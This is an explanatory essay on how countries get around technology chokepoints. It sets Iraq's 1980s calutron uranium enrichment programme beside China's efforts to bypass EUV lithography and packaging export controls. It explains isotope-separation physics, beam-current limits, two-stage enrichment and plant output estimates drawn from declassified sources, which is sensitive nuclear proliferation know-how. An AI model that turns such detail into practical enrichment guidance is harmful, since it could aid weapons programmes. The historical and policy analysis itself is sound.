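# Ways around a technology chokepoint: Iraq's calutrons and the alternatives to EUV and advanced packaging for AI chips

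## What a chokepoint is, in uranium enrichment and in AI chips

A technology chokepoint is an input that seems necessary for a goal and that few suppliers can provide, so a country denied the input should be unable to reach the goal. Since the 1970s, governments have used chokepoints to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly by restricting sales of the plants that produce bomb material. More recently, the United States and its allies have applied the same reasoning to computer chips. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that a single Dutch company builds, and it is barred from selling them to China.

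A country may find a way around a technology that seems essential. In the 1980s Iraq, unable to buy a modern uranium enrichment plant, built its programme around electromagnetic machines of a 1940s design that no export control list covered. UN inspectors did not find them until 1991. Whether China can likewise do without the chipmaking machines it cannot buy is an open question in AI policy, and judging it requires some knowledge of both technologies.

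### Bomb material

A fission bomb works by a chain reaction in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing more neutrons that split other nuclei, all within a tiny fraction of a second. Uranium-235 can sustain such a reaction, but uranium-238, a slightly heavier form (isotope) of the same element, cannot. Uranium from the ground is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235.

Enrichment is any process that raises the share of uranium-235. The Safeguards Glossary (2022) of the IAEA, the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium below 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched (HEU). Most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5%, and weapon-grade material is about 90% or more. The lower the enrichment, the more uranium a chain reaction needs, and as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, the quantity soon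 becomes impractical for a weapon.

Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Their masses differ by just over 1%, and most enrichment methods rely on that difference.

A country can avoid the need for HEU by using plutonium. Inside a nuclear reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can extract it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Some reactors run on natural uranium, and a country that builds one can skip enrichment altogether. A bomb requires only a small amount of either material. The IAEA plans its inspections around the approximate amount from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

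Getting those kilograms would be "the greatest single obstacle" for most countries, according to *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A bomb also needs a design, but the basic principles had been public for decades. Few countries could build supercomputers in the 1980s, so they were scarce enough to control, but a first-generation bomb did not need one. Only the plants that make the material were both necessary and scarce, so the office's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) described them as the principal "chokepoints" for controlling the spread of nuclear weapons.

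Enrichment plants also worried suppliers because making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment effort needed to make bomb material. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 142 kg of uranium-238. At 4% enrichment, 24 kg of that remains, and at 90% only about 0.1 kg. Reactor fuel is therefore more than four-fifths of the way to weapon grade, measured by the uranium-238 removed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations explainer *How do countries create nuclear weapons*, a country that can enrich uranium can often get from reactor fuel to a bomb's worth of material in just months. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that many commercial plants, if their operators reconfigured them, could make enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for hundreds of weapons or more a year. It thought the change would be slow and hard to hide in a gaseous diffusion plant,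 which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and easier in a gas centrifuge plant, which spins the gas at high speed.

In 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device, several industrialised countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain exports of reactors, reprocessing equipment, centrifuges and diffusion systems. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that by 1993 it was very difficult for a would-be nuclear power to buy a complete plant. Equipment for some older enrichment methods remained easier to obtain, including calutrons, the machines Iraq chose. Calutrons separate isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field.

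### How an AI chip is made

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch the pattern into the material or add new material in the same shape. The factory repeats this layer by layer. A modern 7 nm processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The "7 nm" names a node, or generation of manufacturing process. The number was once a measured size and is now only a label, but a smaller number still means smaller transistors and more of them in the same area.

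The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, each a rectangle of patterned silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

A processor die also needs fast memory to be useful as an AI chip. An AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, which the processor has to fetch from memory again and again, and a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Nearly all HBM has come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

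Packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks. Each memory stack needs a thousand or more data connections to the processor, packed more finely than an ordinary circuit board allows. CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) is a packaging method from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes the processor dies for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. It places processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a finely wired base. This gives the processor fast access to memory and lets a designer combine several dies into a processor larger than any one of them. Making the transistors smaller depends on lithography, not packaging.

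Fedasiuk and Torres name processor dies, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips. They consider the dies the most consequential and the hardest to replicate. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, point to a narrower bottleneck, lithography, which they call "the critical chokepoint".

### EUV machines and China's exclusion from them

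Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The older machines still in wide use work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light at 13.5 nm. Almost every material, including glass, absorbs this light, so an EUV machine has to direct it with mirrors. To produce the light, a laser strikes 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV light.

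Only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, sells EUV lithography machines. Fedasiuk and Torres put the price of each at $150 million to $400 million, and ASML's share of immersion DUV shipments at 90%. Carl Zeiss, in Germany, makes the optics and needs months to produce a mirror. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and told Reuters that it then took nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019.

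EUV is so hard to replace because it prints very small features at factory speed. An electron beam can also draw very small features, and in 2025 officials in the Chinese city of Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine with a claimed line width of 8 nm. But the beam draws the pattern on the wafer point by point, while an EUV machine projects a whole pattern at once. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin at CSIS, another Washington think tank, concluded that the Hangzhou machine suits research and prototypes but cannot supply chips in the volumes that advanced AI needs.

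China came close to getting an EUV machine. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. American officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale, but US rules applied only if American parts made up more than 25% of a product's value, and an audit found that the machine fell short, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale, and the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch did not renew it.

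The usual date for the ban on selling EUV machines to China is 2019, although ASML says it has never sold one there. The United States added much broader controls on chip technology in 2022, and Dutch restrictions on the more advanced DUV machines followed in 2023. This chokepoint depends on more than one government, because the United States wanted to deny China EUV machines but only the Netherlands could refuse the export licence.

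### Alternative routes, and three things that resemble them

An alternative route reaches the same goal without the denied input. Iraq's calutrons were one, since they enriched uranium without centrifuges or diffusion barriers. Another is multipatterning, which prints fine chip layers through several exposures on immersion DUV machines. News reports about export controls often don't distinguish such methods from smuggling, copying and the use of old stock, all of which leave the country relying on what suppliers meant to withhold.

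Smuggling means obtaining the denied item itself in breach of the controls. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). ASML rejected this outright, saying that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, which would make moving one secretly close to impossible. The US government has published no evidence, so this unproven allegation only illustrates what smuggling would look like.

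Copying means learning to build the denied item at home. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described an EUV prototype that former ASML engineers had built in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has since shown an EUV light source that it says uses 90% Chinese-made components, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found outside experts who doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. If the copying succeeds, China will have its own supply of EUV machines and little need for a way around them.

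Using stock means relying on supplies obtained before access was cut off. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs Ascend AI chips, reportedly shipped 800,000 of them in 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres write that most used stockpiled TSMC-made wafers that had entered China before US sanctions took effect. Huawei's shipments for that year therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make.

Smuggling, stockpiling and alternative methods each call for a different response. Better customs enforcement can catch smugglers, but it doesn't stop a method that needs no forbidden imports. Stockpiles run out on their own, while an alternative method can keep producing for as long as its inputs last, and suppliers may not know which inputs those are.

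Real programmes mix these categories. China's 7 nm chips combined an alternative route with the use of stock. Chinese firms used multipatterning instead of EUV, but CSIS notes that they did so on DUV machines they had stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect. It is therefore sensible to apply the labels to each input separately, and to be wary of any claim that a country has "beaten" the controls as a whole.

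### Four questions to ask of any route

The existence of a route around a chokepoint is not enough to show that a country can reach its goal that way. Physicists had known since the 1940s that calutrons could enrich uranium, but the method looked too wasteful for anyone to use. Four questions help to decide whether a route will get a country to its goal.

One test of a way around a chokepoint is whether its product does the same job. This is simple to judge for uranium, because a uranium-235 atom is the same whatever machine separated it. The bomb also has a sharp threshold, and a device with too little material gives no significant nuclear yield. Chips have no such threshold. A slower chip can do the same arithmetic, but it takes longer and uses more electricity, so we have to compare whole systems and what they can train or run.

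A way around a chokepoint can be worth pursuing even if it takes many times more money, time and energy than the blocked technology. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full-scale national weapons programme, especially a secret one without outside expertise, could cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal effort to make one or two bombs in the open or with foreign help. Iraq spent roughly that many times more. A company that must sell at a profit would give up long before that point, but governments that regard the goal as a matter of security often do not. Delay is harder to overcome than expense, since a product that arrives five years late may have to compete with newer ones.

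A route that avoids one chokepoint may run into another. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, reported from a single unnamed source that China began mass production of its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026. That looked like a step towards multipatterning without ASML. Six weeks later Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relayed a Financial Times report that the flagship Chinese machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, the machine has shifted China's dependence from ASML to Zeiss.

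Bombs and AI differ most in how large a workaround must grow to meet its goal. A first bomb needs a fixed quantity of material, however much other countries produce. A country that wants AI comparable to the best needs computing power on a scale that its rivals keep raising. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production of those Chinese DUV machines at about five a year, against ASML's 130. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres estimated China's entire output of AI computing capacity at 1 to 2% of what the US-led supply chain produces.

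## How Iraq's calutrons worked and why no control list covered them

Iraq first aimed to make 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium, using 90 electromagnetic separators at a plant planned for Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The separators were based on the calutron, which Ernest Lawrence built at the University of California in 1941 around the magnet of a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Calutrons enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Iraq's engineers called their version "Baghdadtrons". David Albright, who took part in the inspections after the 1991 war, considered some of its features, especially the magnets, more advanced than the wartime American design. His history, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), draws on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqis.

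### Sorting atoms by weight

Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) has four steps: ionise the uranium, accelerate it, bend its path and collect it.

The process starts with a vapour of a uranium compound, usually uranium tetrachloride, in a tank with almost no air. A stream of electrons crosses the vapour and knocks an electron off many of the uranium atoms, leaving positively charged atoms, called ions. Electric and magnetic fields can steer ions but have little effect on neutral atoms.

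An electric field then pulls the ions out through a slit and accelerates them into a beam. Every ion crosses the same voltage, so each gains the same energy, whatever its isotope. At the same energy, a heavier ion moves slightly more slowly than a lighter one but has slightly more momentum.

The beam then passes between the poles of a large electromagnet. The magnetic field pushes each ion at right angles to its direction of travel, which bends its path into a circle. Ions with more momentum follow wider circles, so after half a turn the uranium-238 ions arrive a little further from their starting point than the uranium-235 ions. Two pockets, usually made of graphite, catch the two isotopes separately.

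The two landing places are very close together. For the simplest design, in which the beam turns through 180 degrees in a uniform field, Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, give the distance between them as:

spacing = R × 3/238

Here R is the radius of the beam's path, 238 is the approximate mass of the ions and 3 is the difference in mass between the isotopes. Uranium-238 is about 1.3% heavier than uranium-235. At equal energy, momentum grows with the square root of mass, so the heavier ion follows a circle with a radius about 0.63% larger. After half a turn, each ion is a full diameter from where it started, so the gap between the isotopes is twice the difference in radius, or about 1.26% of R.

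With a radius of 1 m, the spacing is 1.26 cm. Iraq's main production model, the R120, had a radius of 1.2 m, which gives a spacing of about 1.5 cm. Separating the isotopes by this distance required a magnet about 5.5 m across that weighed more than 50 tons, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992). Jay Davis, an accelerator physicist, and David Kay both served on the inspection teams.

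A separator works in batches. At the end of each run, the operators have to shut it down, open the tank and chemically recover the enriched uranium from the pockets. Much of the uranium misses the pockets and lands on the walls and other parts of the tank, so they clean those too and recycle that uranium. Then they pump the air out again and restart the beam.

### Why more current means less purity

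A separator's beam current determines how much uranium it can process. The current, measured in amperes or milliamperes (mA, thousandths of an ampere), shows how many ions arrive each second. Before the Second World War, laboratory machines of this kind ran at less than a millionth of an ampere. That was enough to measure isotopes, but the machines would have needed millennia to produce a useful amount of uranium-235.

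Physicists doubted that they could raise the current far enough, because positive ions repel one another. In a dense beam this repulsion, called space charge, pushes the ions apart, so the two isotopes overlap. William Parkins, who worked on the wartime calutrons, recalled in *Calutron Revisited* (Parkins, 2005) that an instrument of this type cannot tolerate even slight repulsion. Traces of gas left in the tank solved the problem. The beam knocked electrons off the gas, and these electrons cancelled most of the beam's positive charge. Parkins remembered the effect as totally unexpected, although Ivey (2005), in a letter also titled *Calutron Revisited*, pointed out that cathode-ray tubes had relied on something similar in the 1920s.

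That made large currents possible, but they still reduced purity. One way to get more ions out of the source is to accept those that leave at wider angles. Ions of the same isotope that leave at slightly different angles nearly meet again after half a turn, and the remaining blur grows with the square of the angle. Gsponer and Hurni calculate that in the simple 180-degree design, the blur covers the whole gap between the isotopes once ions stray more than 6.4 degrees from the centre of the beam. A bigger magnet does not change this limit, because the gap and the blur both grow in proportion to the radius of the ions' path.

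Wartime designers improved the focus by shaping the magnetic field and increased output by running several beams through one magnet. *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes* (Smyth, 1945), a chapter of the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that this too seemed to have a limit, because extra or stronger beams could spoil the separation. Gsponer and Hurni put the practical limit for an industrial machine at a current of about 100 mA, at which the product is only 10 to 20% uranium-235.

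A little blur contaminates the product so heavily because uranium-238 outnumbers uranium-235 by about 140 to one in natural uranium. Even if every uranium-235 ion lands in the correct pocket, the product is only about 18% uranium-235 if one uranium-238 ion in 30 lands there too. To reach 93% in one pass, the machine could let in only about one uranium-238 ion in 1,800. The Americans considered this, but early studies showed that pushing the separation so far cut the yield "to an impracticably small figure", as Smyth put it.

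Two passes make the task far easier. After a first pass to 18%, only four or five atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, so a second machine can reach 93% even if it lets through one uranium-238 ion in 60. The second machine also handles much less uranium, so it can run a weaker, sharper beam. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used 864 calutrons for the first stage, which reached about 15%, and 288 smaller ones for the second. Iraq planned to use 70 R120 separators to reach 18% and 20 smaller R60s to go from there to 93%.

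### What the Iraqi plant would have made on paper

The current also sets the plant's maximum output, because each ion carries one unit of charge. A current of one ampere carries about 2 × 10^26 uranium ions in a year, weighing about 78 kg. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, so about 0.55 kg of that is uranium-235.

A rule of thumb in Smyth's account gives the same answer. Under this rule, a current of one microampere, a millionth of an ampere, collects about one microgram of uranium-235 in a 16-hour day. A year contains 548 periods of 16 hours, so one ampere running continuously for a year would collect about 548 grams.

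Each R120 was to have four ion sources, each delivering 150 mA, and to collect uranium 55% of the time. For the whole first stage this gives:

- 70 separators × 4 sources × 0.15 A = 42 A
- 42 A × 55% = 23.1 A on average
- 23.1 A × 0.55 kg = 12.7 kg of uranium-235 a year

The beams would have carried about 1.8 tonnes of uranium to produce this amount. Albright gets almost 12 kg by the same method. The difference is mostly due to rounding, since he assumes each separator collected 2,000 grams a month, while the design current implies about 2,140. His 12 kg would have been contained in about 65 kg of 18% material from the first stage, which the second stage would have turned into about 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium. An Iraqi planning study of September 1987 estimated annual production at 12.7 kg. The full plant would therefore have needed more than a year to make 15 kg.

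All these figures assume that no uranium-235 is lost between the first beam and the finished metal, and that the separators collect for 55% of the year. Albright explains that Iraq defined this "availability" as the share of a run that a separator spent collecting, which leaves out the time between runs. So even a plant that met its design would probably have made less than 13 kg.

Some inspectors' estimates were higher. Davis and Kay wrote that Al Tarmiya could have produced 15 to 30 kg a year at design levels. The upper end is hard to reconcile with the design current. If all 42 amperes had flowed continuously for a year, they would have carried about 23 kg of uranium-235, enough for about 25 kg of weapon-grade material. Producing 30 kg would have required stronger beams than Iraq had planned or a richer starting material. Albright found that other estimates above 20 kg assumed availability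 close to 100%, while the engineers were still struggling to approach 55%.

Starting with enriched uranium would have raised output considerably, because the beam carries the same number of ions whatever their isotope. Uranium enriched to 2.5% contains about three and a half times as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, and output should rise in about the same proportion. Iraqi estimates of output from such feed ranged from roughly 40 to 50 kg a year, although one plan put it at only 27 kg unless the second-stage machines could handle more current. Iraq looked abroad for low-enriched uranium that was not under international inspection and, by its own account, failed to get any.

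### How the method became public

Between January and June 1945, Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant produced about 6 kg of weapon-grade uranium a month, nearly six times the rate Iraq later planned. By the middle of that year, gaseous diffusion had proved a cheaper way to obtain uranium-235. Soon after the war, the United States declared the plant obsolete and began to shut it down, keeping a few dozen calutrons to separate isotopes for research and medicine.

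The United States then declassified calutron technology in stages. It released much of the underlying physics in the late 1940s, and a series of research volumes on the electromagnetic project appeared between 1949 and 1952. In 1952 it released design and operating data for single calutrons but withheld information about the production plant. Physics Today's *Isotron Declassified* (1952) reported the release, at about the same time, of data on the isotron, a rival electromagnetic separator from Princeton. More specialised calutron reports began to appear in late 1955, and in 1956 declassification extended to the design, capacity and performance of whole electromagnetic plants.

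The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, discussed that last step on 4 April 1956 while preparing for talks with Britain and Canada on what to declassify. The minutes, *Meeting No. 1190* (1956), record some of its reasoning. The commissioners briefly weighed releasing "obsolete methods of isotope separation", which included the electromagnetic one. Gaseous diffusion was still in use, and Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, opposed even lowering its classification, partly because he considered it related to weapons production. The electromagnetic method had supplied material for an actual weapon, but by 1956 the commission was treating it mainly as an out-of-date industrial process.

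The commission had reasons for openness besides obsolescence. Under US law it could keep information secret only if publication would pose an undue risk to national security, and one official warned that needless secrecy made the whole system less effective. Calutrons also contained little that a government could hide. As Gsponer and Hurni point out, mass spectrometers, electron microscopes and particle accelerators use the same principles, and physicists around the world were already working with ion sources, strong magnets and vacuum tanks. But they also describe a belief at the time that no country would ever use the method to make the relatively large amounts of uranium a bomb requires, and publication was much riskier if that belief was wrong.

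Iraq could not learn everything from the open literature. Smyth had warned in 1945 that theory could not yet predict exactly how ions would behave in a calutron, and that the wartime team had relied on trial, intuition and what he called the "feel" of the problem. Iraq started from the published American data, but *EMIS Procurement* (ISIS, 2003) reports that Iraq later ran into such severe problems that it also sought classified information on the American programme. ISIS, the Institute for Science and International Security, is a Washington research group that studies nuclear proliferation.

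### Iraq's choice in 1981

Iraqi interest in the method went back to the 1970s. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and asked detailed questions about how an unusually large magnet was built. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reports that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar had sent him. Jaffar, a physicist trained in Britain, had published a dozen papers on accelerator experiments at Birmingham and CERN before he led Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. He therefore had years of experience with the kind of equipment used in calutrons when he was choosing among enrichment methods.

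Iraq made the formal decision after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Later that year, an evaluation led by Jaffar ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second. It judged gas centrifuges too difficult for Iraq at that point.

Albright lists the advantages that Iraq saw in the method. The scientific literature covered it well, and the basic problems looked straightforward to master. Iraq could design and build the main equipment for its prototypes at home, and the feed material was fairly easy to make and handle. The main parts of a separator are also large and static, which Albright considered a special advantage for engineers with little experience. A centrifuge rotor, by contrast, spins so fast that a small error in its shape or balance can destroy it.

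The separators also worked independently. A diffusion plant has hundreds of linked stages, none of which enriches the uranium much. An electromagnetic plant needs only two stages, each made up of many machines side by side. If one machine breaks down, the others keep running, and the owner can start with a few and add more later. American planners had valued the same flexibility in September 1942, when no other method had yet produced an appreciable amount of separated uranium-235. Smyth wrote that the electromagnetic plant looked to them "very expensive, but it also looked certain and relatively quick".

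Calutrons also appealed to Iraq because their parts were easier to obtain. Iraq's evaluation noted that the main equipment and the software for designing it appeared on no international export control list. Iraq judged that diffusion would have required many controlled items that it could not make itself. Davis and Kay describe the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics for calutrons as "uncontrolled items available to any research laboratory". Governments had built their controls around the enrichment methods they expected countries to use.

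Iraq also recorded the drawbacks of the process. It required long research and development before serious production could begin, was expensive, needed a great deal of labour and used uranium inefficiently. The Americans had dropped it for much the same reasons. Iraq hoped computers could take over some of the work of running the machines. It could also tolerate the heavy power use better than most countries, because it had cheap electricity and large hydroelectric plants that often stood idle. Al Tarmiya had its own 175 MW substation.

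### What still came from abroad

Although Iraq chose uncontrolled equipment, ISIS found that the programme still depended heavily on imports, because at first Iraq could not make most of the components, particularly in the numbers a factory would need.

The magnets at Al Tarmiya needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron, a pure form that magnetises easily. Iraq bought more than 5,600 tonnes in Europe for the whole programme, including 3,600 tonnes for Al Tarmiya, and did the final machining of the imported pieces at home. It also had a foundry built under a foreign contract, but the foundry could not produce iron of the right quality until June 1990. By 1991 Iraq had made about 2,000 tonnes for Al Tarmiya.

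Iraq never learned to make the special copper conductor for the magnet coils. When the United Nations imposed a trade embargo in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq had received about 540 of the 600 tonnes it had ordered for the production separators, almost enough for Al Tarmiya. Iraq also imported all the vacuum pumps, as well as the graphite for the collectors, because its attempt to make graphite had gone badly.

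The plant would also have needed almost 1,500 power supplies. Iraq imported about 40 high-voltage units for the R120s and copied some of them, but most of the parts in the copies were foreign too. When inspectors asked Jaffar whether Iraq could have built power supplies from scratch, he suggested that it would have needed a lot to start with.

By 1990 Iraq could make separators, but ISIS concluded that the country still needed imports to continue and expand the programme. EMIS required many common inputs instead of a few scarce ones, and Iraq could seek them from companies in several countries. A general embargo could threaten that supply, but the nuclear control lists of the 1980s did not.

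The quantities might still have given the programme away, because a university laboratory may need one large magnet but not thousands of tonnes of magnet iron. Davis and Kay leave open whether purchases on this scale should have alerted intelligence agencies. Each order looked ordinary by itself, so to spot the programme someone would have had to add the orders together and work out what they could be for.

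### Why experts had dismissed calutrons

Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons "a major prewar intelligence error" and attribute it to national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Even after inspectors had begun to uncover the programme, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had committed so much to the method.

The historical record gave some reason to doubt that any sensible government would choose electromagnetic enrichment. The Soviet Union used it in 1949 to raise 400 grams of partly enriched uranium to weapon grade, but gave the method lower priority once its diffusion plant worked. Britain built a large separator but saw no need to develop the technology for mass production after its diffusion plant succeeded. France and China also had calutrons but did not use them for large-scale uranium enrichment. But all these countries had built diffusion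 plants or received help in building them, so their choices were little evidence of what a country would do if it could not get one.

Many experts also judged the method by its performance in the Second World War. Davis and Kay argue that these experts failed to allow for modern electronics and computer controls, which could shorten the time between runs and keep the beams steadier. This criticism is fair about the method's potential but less persuasive about Iraq's machines, which were still well short of their design performance when the Gulf War stopped them.

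The Los Angeles Times opinion article *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* (1991) argued that intelligence agencies had been watching modern methods while Iraq turned to the oldest and best documented one. It added that iron cores and copper wire were too common for anyone ever to control their export. The article also shows how quickly opinion swung from underestimating Iraq's program to greatly overestimating it. It suggested that Iraq might already have massive amounts of enriched uranium, and reported a belief among "knowledgeable people" that, without the war, Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of 1991.

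At least one physicist, André Gsponer, had given a warning. He was working at CERN in 1979 when the Iraqi engineer came to ask about the magnet. A colleague told him about the visit, and he concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. In a 1980 paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he argued that advances in electromagnetic separation had made it a proliferation risk, and he named Iraq. By his account, he could not interest the disarmament community.

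Erkman and colleagues go further and argue that Western governments never made an effective attempt to stop Iraq's programme, which suggests to them that its existence was politically useful. Gsponer's story shows that someone who worked near such a magnet and had been reading about the military uses of accelerators could recognise the warning signs in 1979, but it does not establish that any government had drawn the same conclusion and chosen to keep quiet.

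## What Iraq's calutrons had produced when inspectors found them in 1991

When UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's calutron programme in the summer of 1991, it had produced about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and a few grams of highly enriched uranium after nine years of work. Iraq's first target had been 15 kg of weapon-grade material. How close Iraq was to that target depends mostly on how soon its engineers could have made the separators work as designed, and people who studied the programme closely disagree about that.

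### How inspectors found the programme

The UN Security Council set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, which required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons material and the plants for making it. The IAEA was to check the declaration through inspections in Iraq. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no such material.

Before the war, the IAEA had visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Al Tuwaitha, twice a year, but only the parts that Iraq had declared. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the first team arrived in May looking for centrifuges. Bombs had hit every important building at Al Tuwaitha, and the Iraqis had since wrecked some of them further and scattered rubble to hide evidence. The inspectors found no enrichment machines at Al Tarmiya either. Iraq said it had made transformers there, but that did not explain the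 site's huge power supply or its rows of identical electrical cabinets.

The Allies had bombed Al Tarmiya without knowing what it was, though planners thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Davis and Kay recount that an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Hundreds of Iraqis then rushed to remove equipment. The rush persuaded the Allies that the site mattered, and they destroyed it in large raids, along with an identical complex at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of Baghdad.

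Better evidence came between the first and second inspections. A defector who fled Iraq during the first visit described working as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs near Al Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. These turned out to be parts of separator magnets. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme also studied the first team's photographs of Al Tarmiya.

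The second team went to Iraq to find the calutrons. According to the United Nations, guards at the Abu Gharaib army barracks turned the inspectors away on 23 and 25 June and let them in on the 26th, after the equipment had gone. Until then the inspectors had given at least six hours' notice of each visit, but on 28 June they arrived without notice at a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. The guards refused to open the gate but let some of the team climb a water tower inside the fence, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed its load. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched the photographers but did not get the film. Iraq later assembled a substitute convoy at Fallujah, and the inspectors spent two days documenting that it did not contain what they had photographed.

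Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July, under the threat of tighter sanctions. It admitted to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods, and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported. Its crews had buried most of the equipment in the desert. They had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but Thorne writes that the metal was too thick.

Before the war, Iraq hid the Al Tarmiya plant well. It buried the power lines that would have revealed how much electricity the plant used, and it did not build the air defences and multiple fences that analysts might have expected around the site, although the whole area was a military exclusion zone. The separators were much harder to hide once Iraq had to move them out of the building, because each magnet weighed more than 50 tons.

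### What the machines had made

Inspectors could check Iraq's declarations against monthly progress reports they seized in Baghdad in September 1991. Albright used these reports to work out how the separators had performed.

The separators at Al Tuwaitha were experimental. The first, with a beam radius of 400 mm and a current of about 1 mA, separated uranium in January 1986. Three machines with a radius of 1,000 mm (R100s) and one with a radius of 500 mm (the R50) began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988. By the end of 1990 the site had produced about 640 g of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2%. The R100s were supposed to reach 12%.

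These machines broke down often. In November 1990, one of their best months, operators started 26 runs on the R100s, but only 14 got as far as collecting enriched uranium. Faults such as short circuits in the ion source ended the others early. The month's runs produced 44 g of uranium enriched to 6.5%.

The 640 g included 7.3 g of HEU, with an average enrichment of 24%. The most enriched sample was slightly over 40% uranium-235 and weighed about 0.06 g. The operators made all of the HEU in 1989 by running the R50 for maximum purity, which sacrificed almost all its output. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the programme, told Albright that this was partly a trick to quiet critics of Jaffar, whose project was far behind schedule. Iraqi production records fit that explanation, because they show HEU in only one short period.

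Between February and September 1990, Iraq installed eight of the 70 large R120 separators planned for the first stage at Al Tarmiya, its intended production plant. By January 1991 it had begun work on another 17 but finished none of them, and it had installed none of the 20 smaller R60s planned for the second stage. The table compares the design with the performance in late 1990, using Albright's figures and the average availability Iraq declared to the inspectors, as reported in the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991).

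| Al Tarmiya, first stage | Design | Late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| R120 separators installed | 70 | 8 |
| Current at each collector | 150 mA | Often no more than 100 mA |
| Availability | 55% | About 15% |
| Enrichment of product | 18% | About 4% |
| Uranium-235 collected by eight separators in a month | 115 g | 6 g |

The last row compares the design with the best month Iraq declared, November 1990, when the eight separators made about 150 g of uranium at 4%. That uranium contained 6 g of uranium-235, or about 5% of the design figure. At the same rate per separator, all 70 R120s would have needed about 22 years to collect the uranium-235 in 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

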